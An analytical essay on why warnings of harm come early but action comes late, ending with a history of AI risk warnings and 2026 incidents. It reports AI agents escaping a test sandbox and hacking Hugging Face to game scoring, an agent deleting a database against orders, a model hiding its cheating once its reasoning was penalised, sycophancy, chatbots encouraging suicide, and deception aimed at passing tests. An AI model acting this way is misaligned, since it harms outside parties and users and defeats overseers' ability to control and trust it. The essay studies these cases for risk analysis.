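Readers of Lucy Deane's report on asbestos today know how many people asbestos went on to kill, which makes her few lines look more important. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975), Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement.

Fischhoff gave people a short account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. *Hindsight bias* lists four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. He randomly assigned people to five groups. He didn't tell one group the ending, and he told each of the other four that a different ending had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given only the information in the account, and rated how much each detail had mattered. He repeated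 this with other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967.

People gave a higher probability to whichever ending they had heard, even if it was unlikely or untrue, and the ending also changed which details they thought were important. Real knowledge of history could not explain the effect, because at least three of the four endings were false. In a second experiment, people who knew the outcome overestimated how much they would have known without being told, and in a third they overestimated what other people had known.

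In a more recent experiment, reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people judging with hindsight gave the actual outcome an average probability of 61%, compared with 50% when they tried to judge without it. Those who had judged with hindsight first lowered their estimates by about ten points when asked to set aside their knowledge of the outcome. This suggests that people can correct for hindsight bias better than Fischhoff thought.

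Attempts to repeat his original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one success and two failures. The success, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), had 890 participants, and one of the failures, a Brazilian study, had 431.

Knowing the outcome can also distort memory. Blank, a psychologist, describes a study in which people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later remembered their predictions as more accurate than they had been. This is a reason to prefer dated documents to the recollections of people who took part in the events they describe, including those who wrote the agency's case studies.

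The agency asked its authors to judge decisions by "the spirit of the times", but people find this difficult even when they try. Hindsight cannot create a warning such as Clark's letter about leaded petrol, though, which still exists and names the harm. It mainly affects how convincing readers think the letter should have been in 1922. The dates of first warnings are therefore more reliable than claims that officials had enough evidence to act on them. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) points out that people can also become overconfident about the future when the past seems unsurprising.

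### When prevention works

As Merton's point about predictions implies, a warning that people act on can later look mistaken. This happened with nitrites, which manufacturers add to bacon and other cured meat. Scientists had found that nitrites can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body, and in the late 1970s American officials considered a ban but decided against it because nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. Instead, in 1978 they required manufacturers to use less nitrite and add a substance related to vitamin C that blocks the reaction. Within the first year of a monitoring programme, almost all bacon had no measurable amount of these chemicals. The 1998 booklet still described the episode as one of the great unfounded scares.

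In the early 1970s the United States also banned meat from sheep and goats with scrapie, a brain disease, from food for people and animals. The European Environment Agency thinks this may have helped the country avoid mad cow disease, but no one knows what would have happened without the ban. The same uncertainty applies to the repairs for the year 2000 computer fault, which the agency named as a possible false alarm.

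The agency's favourite example of precaution is the removal of a pump handle in London in 1854, but it is hard to tell how many lives this saved. About 500 people died of cholera in ten days around Golden Square. John Snow, a physician, found that nearly all of the 83 victims he investigated had drunk from one pump in Broad Street. Most experts believed that cholera spread through bad air, but the authorities removed the pump's handle the day after Snow recommended it. He was right about the cause, but the outbreak was already declining by then.

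Prevention can distort both figures in the invented example. Suppose governments had acted on two of the eight correct warnings and prevented all the harm. A historian would then find eight disasters, six of which someone had predicted. A critic who counted warnings would score only 6 of 38 as correct, or 16%, because the two most useful warnings would look like false alarms. Historians can partly correct for this by looking for cases of successful prevention. According to PreventionWeb, five of the stories in the agency's 2013 volume show the benefits of a quick response.

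### Warnings about the distant future

Most of the collected warnings concern products that people were already making. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* instead looked for efforts to prevent a danger that did not exist yet, to see whether they offered lessons for work on the risks of AI. The search used six criteria:

- the danger was unlike earlier problems;
- most credible scientists were not very worried;
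- the prediction was complicated;
- the response was useful only against that danger;
- people had little chance to learn from feedback as they went along;
- they began at least fifteen years before they expected the danger to arrive.

The search found four examples that fitted fairly well, all about nuclear weapons: Wells's novel, and Szilárd's secret patent, campaign for secrecy and letter with Einstein. Since three involve Szilárd and all four concern the same danger, they amount to little more than one case. AI Impacts judged only how well the examples fitted the criteria, not whether the efforts worked. Finding so few could mean that people rarely try to prevent such distant dangers, or that historians forget the attempts when the danger never arrives. The criteria are also very narrow. Asilomar fails at least one because the scientists who raised the alarm were leaders in their field.

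In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reviewed past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much about how accurate such forecasts are in general. Many were too vague to check, and few forecasters had given probabilities. There was also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as assuming that current trends would continue, so even a correct forecast might have been an easy one. Neither people who claim to foresee a danger decades away nor people who claim that such forecasts always fail can therefore support their claim with a good record of similar forecasts.

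Nanotechnology, which involves making and using materials and devices on the scale of molecules, attracted a famous warning of this kind. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build copies of themselves from common materials. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, the number would double 36 times in ten hours, and one machine would become

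2^36 ≈ 69 billion

Drexler calculated that self-replicating machines would outweigh the Earth within two days if they did not run out of material first. People called this danger "grey goo". His warning was fairly specific, since he described both the harm and the machine that would cause it.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that such machines could not work. The "fingers" they needed to move single atoms would also be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit into the space and would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler replied that living cells already build complicated molecules without such fingers. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing would not require self-copying machines, so an accident was unlikely, though someone might still build them deliberately.

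Nobody has made such a machine. The warning has not come true, but it isn't clearly a false alarm either, because the conditions Drexler described have never existed. Someone counting warnings could reasonably class it as mistaken or undecided, and choices like this can change the totals considerably.

Meanwhile companies began to sell sunscreens, coatings and other products containing very small particles, which raised more ordinary questions about health. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no sign that self-copying machines would be developed soon, and recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances and test them. In 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes, which are shaped much like asbestos fibres, caused similar inflammation when injected into mice. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of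 nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans in 2014.

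## When warnings about AI came, and when they were acted on

Like Drexler's warning about self-copying machines, the first warnings about AI concerned something nobody could build. In the 1950s and 1960s, when the best programs could play draughts reasonably well, a few mathematicians predicted that intelligent machines might escape human control. Later warnings were specific enough to check, and companies have since released AI systems to hundreds of millions of people, so we can fill in most of the five dates.

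### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, warned about intelligent machines on a BBC radio discussion programme in about 1951. In his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (reprinted in Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*). His warning was general because he did not explain what would have to go wrong first.

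In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closer to explaining why warnings might come late. He described a program that learned to play draughts. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics he might not have foreseen. Because such machines could also work much faster than people, Wiener worried that one might finish a task before anyone understood what it was doing, so that human criticism would be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

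Wiener warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsold stock before he realised he should have stopped it. A machine that learned strategy from war games might pursue a win on points even if the country would not survive it. Wiener advised people to be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, replied in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and produces only what people have put into it. Even if Samuel was right, the owner of the bottle factory still goes bankrupt, because his instruction did not account for how many bottles he could sell.

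The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway improvement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) argues that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design an even better machine, which could do the same. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

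Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* notes that people who quote this passage often leave out the condition. They also tend to leave out the opening sentence of Good's paper, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was recommending the technology as much as warning about it. According to the writer James Barrat, Good had changed his mind by 1998 and suspected that "survival" should be "extinction".

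The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a much more detailed warning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine could pursue almost any goal more effectively if it stayed switched on and acquired more resources. A very capable machine with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, might therefore use up materials that people need and resist being switched off. It might also behave well in tests until it was so powerful that its makers could no longer stop it.

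Bostrom named a harm, a mechanism and the conditions for it, so his warning counts as specific. But one of those conditions was a machine far more capable than any that existed. Szilárd's patent had a similar gap, because it described a chain reaction but didn't identify an atom that could sustain it.

### Predictions that people could test

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI and two American universities set superintelligence aside. They asked how an ordinary machine that learns from experience might cause accidents, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

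- side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room;
- reward hacking, in which the machine gets a good score without doing the job, for example by covering its camera so that it sees no mess;
- limited oversight, when people can check only a little of the work and the machine has to learn from cheaper signs of success;
- unsafe exploration, such as trying out a wet mop on an electrical socket;
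- a change of setting, when habits the robot learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

Researchers soon saw some of these failures. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, so the program steered in circles through the same few targets and never finished the race. It still scored about 20% higher on average than human players. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that leading models sometimes tampered with the code that timed or scored their work instead of doing the task properly.

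Medicine provided an example of a change of setting. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested programs that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the programs did worse on images from hospitals other than the ones that had supplied their training data. An expensive side effect followed in July 2025, when an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a user's live database after he had told it to change nothing. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task step by step with software tools.)

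Even with these cases, the 2016 paper was an imperfect forecast. Its five categories are so broad that most accidents would fit at least one, researchers had already seen small examples of reward hacking, and the paper gave no dates or probabilities. But more than six years before chatbots came into wide use, it described failures that anyone could look for.

### Harms found after release

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using, and the new version flattered people excessively. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

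OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. This was the problem of limited oversight from the 2016 list, because clicks are an easy way to measure success but can reward flattery, which people often like. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, its other measurements looked good, and it released the model anyway.

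Researchers had known about the fault since at least December 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them. A follow-up in 2023 found similar behaviour in five AI assistants. OpenAI therefore had a specific warning but had not turned it into a check that could stop a release.

Chatbots' replies to suicidal users led to much more serious complaints. In 2020 the French health technology company Nabla tested GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's models, with an invented patient. When the patient asked whether to end their life, the program replied that they should. Developers later trained chatbots to suggest helplines instead, and in short tests they usually did. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

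By then families had begun to sue. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. She alleged that her son had become dependent on one of them before his suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months. OpenAI denied responsibility. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle the Setzer case and several others.

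Lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots do this kind of harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people

Many of them would have had such thoughts without the chatbot, and some may have found it helpful. As with RotaShield, researchers would have to separate any cases caused by chatbots from the many that would have happened anyway. Without waiting for that evidence, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November.

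### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models, running as agents, worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the public internet. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

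Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not identify its owner. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI was among those affected. On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI then realised that its own agents had carried out the attack, and told the public on 21 July.

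OpenAI's incident report also lists signs the company had missed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the alert to a test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, other staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They shut the service down and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

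The first of these signs came more than six weeks before the attack, and the June alert two weeks before. The case resembles Three Mile Island, where Dunn's memo about the same fault had gone unheeded inside the company for a year. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the importance of the messages between agents. Hindsight probably makes the June alert look clearer than it was, since security teams see many alerts. That excuse is weaker for the takeover that staff found on 5 July, because they knew at the time that it was serious.

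Outsiders know only part of what happened. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. For May and June, the public relies mainly on OpenAI's own account. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), METR estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR cautioned that the records were incomplete and that it had used AI to help read them.

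Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the solutions to their test exercises, while METR concluded they were trying to manipulate how the test was scored. Either would be reward hacking, and would mean the agents attacked a real company to do better on a test. The damage was limited. Hugging Face found the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests.

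Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta admitted in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his claim that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested the allegations, and losing control of an agent does not mean it attacked anyone. If the figures are right, the public learned of only about a third of the incidents.

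### The Medicare files

The lawsuit also mentions incidents involving Australian government websites. On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

That was 84 days after the agent opened the files and at least ten days after the company found out. Until then, the officials responsible for the files had no warning from OpenAI to act on. Before August, OpenAI could not have warned them because it did not know what its agent had done. After that, the company knew while the Australian government still did not, much as American manufacturers knew about the dangers of vinyl chloride before regulators did.

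AI harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, before it was deployed. Most of the damage came from a research prototype that OpenAI had used only in testing and never intended to release. Recombinant DNA and the altered flu viruses could also have caused harm before deployment, through a laboratory accident. A regulator who examines only finished products would examine a system like the prototype too late, or never.

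### Models held back

AI companies have also acted on warnings before release. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared that people would use the full version to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by present standards and the alarm was probably false, but the precaution delayed the full release by only nine months.

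OpenAI had better evidence in 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its own safety rules. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. When the release began two days later, the public version refused advanced cyberattack requests, and only a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities.

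At the end of September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This warning was about one model, and the company acted on it before the public could use the model.

OpenAI did not hold back for long. *AI #196*, a late-November issue of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, mentions that the company had already released Astra 6.2. Outsiders cannot easily tell how thoroughly it had corrected the fault. The decision to hold back also came two months after the Hugging Face attack, which had shown what such a fault could lead to. OpenAI acted early on GPT-6.1, but only after an accident with an earlier model.

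### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI company staff signed a letter calling for a slowdown. The argument reached a much larger audience in September. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) traces the new alarm to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years.

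On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had helped write the 2016 list of problems, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that they coordinate the speed of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

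Franzen, a journalist, is unconvinced that extinction is likely. He expects that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other AI systems to defend themselves. He worries more about what people will do to each other with AI. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe close to zero, even though AI agents had broken into his company.

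The first part of Franzen's argument is weak. Wiener's and Bostrom's warnings depend on the possibility that a machine could be very capable and still have the wrong goal, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled enough to break into a real company over a test. But Delangue has a point, since a break-in of this kind is very little evidence about the probability of extinction. Hubinger's estimate of 10% and Delangue's of near zero are both personal judgements.

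Government responses were mixed. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan in August to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test models across the industry, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea. Yet in September President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, dismissed the concern that AI was developing faster than people could control it. American states had done more than Congress to regulate AI, and by late November some senators were also calling for federal action.

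### The end of 2026

Companies that want to slow down together need some way to compare their speed. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

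perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that raises this to 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI published figures for its own models over time and called on other companies to do the same. The measure has the advantage of being a single number, but it depends on which text the companies use and how they divide it into words. It also describes a model after its first stage of training, so it could miss abilities gained later.

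In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's behaviour and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

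As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. A company that trained four such models in a year would wait a total of 56 days under Anthropic's rule and 240 to 360 days under the proposed law, though it could continue its research with older models during those waits.

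Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before companies train a model, before they use it internally and before they sell it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such rules would at least cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far an AI system could exceed human intelligence.

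Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, in the documents for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches still believes that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has also given up some engineering work on its models' abilities. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from that work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

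Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic is trying to set an example of responsible practice while competing to build superintelligence, and he considers even its best practice "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a company could keep every promise in Dario Amodei's essay and still take an unacceptable risk. The promises still had some influence. In early December, Mowshowitz's newsletter described OpenAI as allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators.

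Estimates in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggest that the United States could regulate AI without first reaching an agreement with China, though opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would overtake it. Chinese companies are an estimated six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies held back each new model for six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait longer for something to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting American computing power would shrink the lead more. These are estimates for a policy nobody has tried.

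### The dates compared

So far, AI fits the claim that people act late better than the claim that they learn of harms late. For each harm in the table, someone specifically warned about it before the relevant systems were widely used, but companies took their main precautions only after people had complained, sued or suffered a break-in. The exceptions are the restrictions on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1, both from the past few months.

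But the table can include only harms that people have already noticed or imagined. Chatbots have been in wide use for less than four years, and Merewether found no disease in the group of asbestos workers who had been in the job for about that long. If AI is doing some slow harm that nobody has thought of, the claim of late knowledge will also turn out to be true.

| | Flattery | Chatbots and self-harm | Agents exceeding their limits | Loss of control of superintelligent AI |
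|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | none |
| Wide use | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | none |
| First specific warning | 2022 | 2020 | 2016 | 2014 |
| Accepted evidence of harm | 2025 | still disputed | 2025 to 2026 | none |
| Effective action | from 2025, partial | from 2025, partial | from 2026, partial | too early to judge |

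## Whether advanced AI allows learning after deployment

AI companies have so far taken most of their precautions after something went wrong. People made cars, aircraft and medicines safer in much the same way, by using them and studying the failures. Some researchers think this can work for advanced AI too, while others fear that nobody could correct the first grave failure.

The hopeful argument rests on five premises:

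1. Smaller failures of the same kind come before grave ones.
2. People notice the smaller failures and understand them correctly.
3. There is enough time to respond.
4. People can still change or withdraw the system.
5. Companies and governments do respond.

The argument needs all five. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were true would be

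0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

The 90% figure is invented, and the premises are not really independent, because people with more time to respond also have more time to notice. But someone who finds every premise likely could still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

### The case for learning from use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control and expect it to transform society over decades. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

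Their main reason is that a better AI method changes little by itself. Someone has to turn it into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factories gained much from it only after owners rearranged the machines around production lines and gave workers more freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, in fields such as insurance and criminal justice, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

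If AI spreads slowly, people will have time to learn from accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can identify AI's risks well before deployment, so they put more weight on resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and limit the damage. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organizations, because many products would then depend on the same few models and share their faults. They leave military AI out of their argument.

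OpenAI has made a related case for releasing AI gradually. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that successive releases give people and governments time to understand the technology, and let the company correct its mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that it had been cautious with GPT-2 because it then imagined one sudden leap to human-level AI, and thought it could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now expected many smaller steps, and thought the best way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

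The money OpenAI earns from releases is also a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong. Altman conceded that the balance between the benefits and dangers of releasing systems could shift, and said the company would then change its plans.

### Smaller failures first

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations do not trust a new system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone considered putting such a machine in charge of a factory.

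The record so far gives them some support. Reward hacking appeared in a boat-racing game in 2016, ten years before it apparently led agents to attack Hugging Face. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who also use the boat example, expected agents trained to pursue a single score to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, and the attack is evidence against that. It also exposed a gap in their argument about trust, because nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face.

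Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the most pessimistic account in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that weaker systems will fail first and that engineers will learn from these failures. But they argue that engineers can practise only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and that what they learn must then work on the first attempt with a system strong enough to do so. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth for years but cannot bring back for repairs after launch, and conditions in space are never quite the same as in the tests. Engineers can launch another probe if one fails, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that everyone would die if a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals escaped control.

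A critic can reply that progress will produce many systems in between, some able to do serious but survivable harm, and that engineers can learn from those. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that, however gradual the progress, some system must be the first that could win. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this framing. They think people have always become more powerful by using tools, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI systems of their own. On that view, there may never be a system that could win. That conclusion depends on the people's own AI systems staying on their side, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

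If a machine might behave well until it is powerful, as Bostrom warned, people can learn less from small failures. In *Superintelligence* he imagined years in which AI systems caused fewer accidents as they became more intelligent. People would naturally conclude that more intelligent systems are safer. They would be right about systems too simple to plan, but a system capable of hiding its aims would have an equally good record.

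Ordinary products have passed tests by behaving differently during them, although people designed them to. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in America with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeated laboratory tests never revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem in 2013 and 2014 by measuring the exhaust while the cars were being driven.

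Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters for AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system is deceptive, and that each test has a 30% chance of exposing a deceptive system. An honest system always passes. If the system passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is deceptive falls to

0.1 × 0.7^10 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7^10) ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. But if a deceptive system can recognise every test, as the cars did, the chance is still 10% after ten tests or ten thousand.

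Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem. They say defenders can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on safeguards outside the model if both fail. They also note that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. This is somewhat encouraging, because the hopeful argument predicts early failures such as clumsy deception in weak systems. However, methods that catch clumsy deception may not catch a more skilled deceiver.

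### Noticing and understanding failures

A failure teaches people little if they cannot tell what caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually establish whether the vehicle was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, which implies that people will misread or miss some of the warnings.

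Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool from the American company Epic that was meant to warn hospital doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor say this helps explain why complex AI spreads slowly in medicine. But the case can equally support the conclusion that it spreads quickly, because hundreds of American hospitals were already using the tool when University of Michigan researchers published those results in 2021.

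People can also notice a fault and remove only the sign of it. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker reported on a model that cheated at programming tasks and often stated its intention to cheat in the reasoning it wrote before acting. When the researchers penalised these statements, the model learned to leave many of them out but continued to cheat. Anyone who checked only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was largely solved.

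Slow harm is hard to notice for a different reason. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that the danger from AI today is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, and its effects would spread far beyond the bombed areas. If the comparison is right, there is unlikely to be one unmistakable disaster that alerts people to the harm.

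### Time to respond

Learning from a failure takes time. If people need a time D to understand it and a time R to correct it, they avoid the grave failure only when

D + R < G

where G is the gap between the two failures. At Three Mile Island, G was 18 months. Dunn's memo came after only five, but R took too long. In OpenAI's case, only 46 days separated the first sign that its agents were reaching the internet from the attack on Hugging Face.

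Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gap to be long for most uses of AI. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. That survey is now two years old and preceded the wide use of agents. Any such figure is also a poor guide to how much time is left, because it measures how quickly customers adopt AI, and a company can use its most capable system for its own research before any customer has access to it.

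People who expect the gap to be short often cite METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then works out how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half of them. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. In three years there would then be

36 / 4 = 9 doublings, and 2^9 = 512

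so a model that could manage a one-hour task would be followed by one that could manage 512 hours of work, or nearly 13 working weeks. With a doubling time of seven months, the same three years would multiply the length by only about 35, which is less than one working week. A fairly small disagreement about the trend therefore leads to very different forecasts, and nobody knows whether either trend will continue.

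Researchers also dispute what METR's figure means. Most of the tasks involve software and have results a computer can score, while real work is often messier. A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for many jobs, and the tasks it can complete 80% of the time are much shorter. Few of the tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI tests have a more general problem, because the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles what professionals do. For example, a high score on the bar exam is weak evidence that a model could practise law.

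The time horizon also doesn't measure danger. A model that can do three months of bookkeeping may be harmless, while an agent with the right permissions could shut down a power station with a single command. The harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it can access and how well other people have protected their systems.

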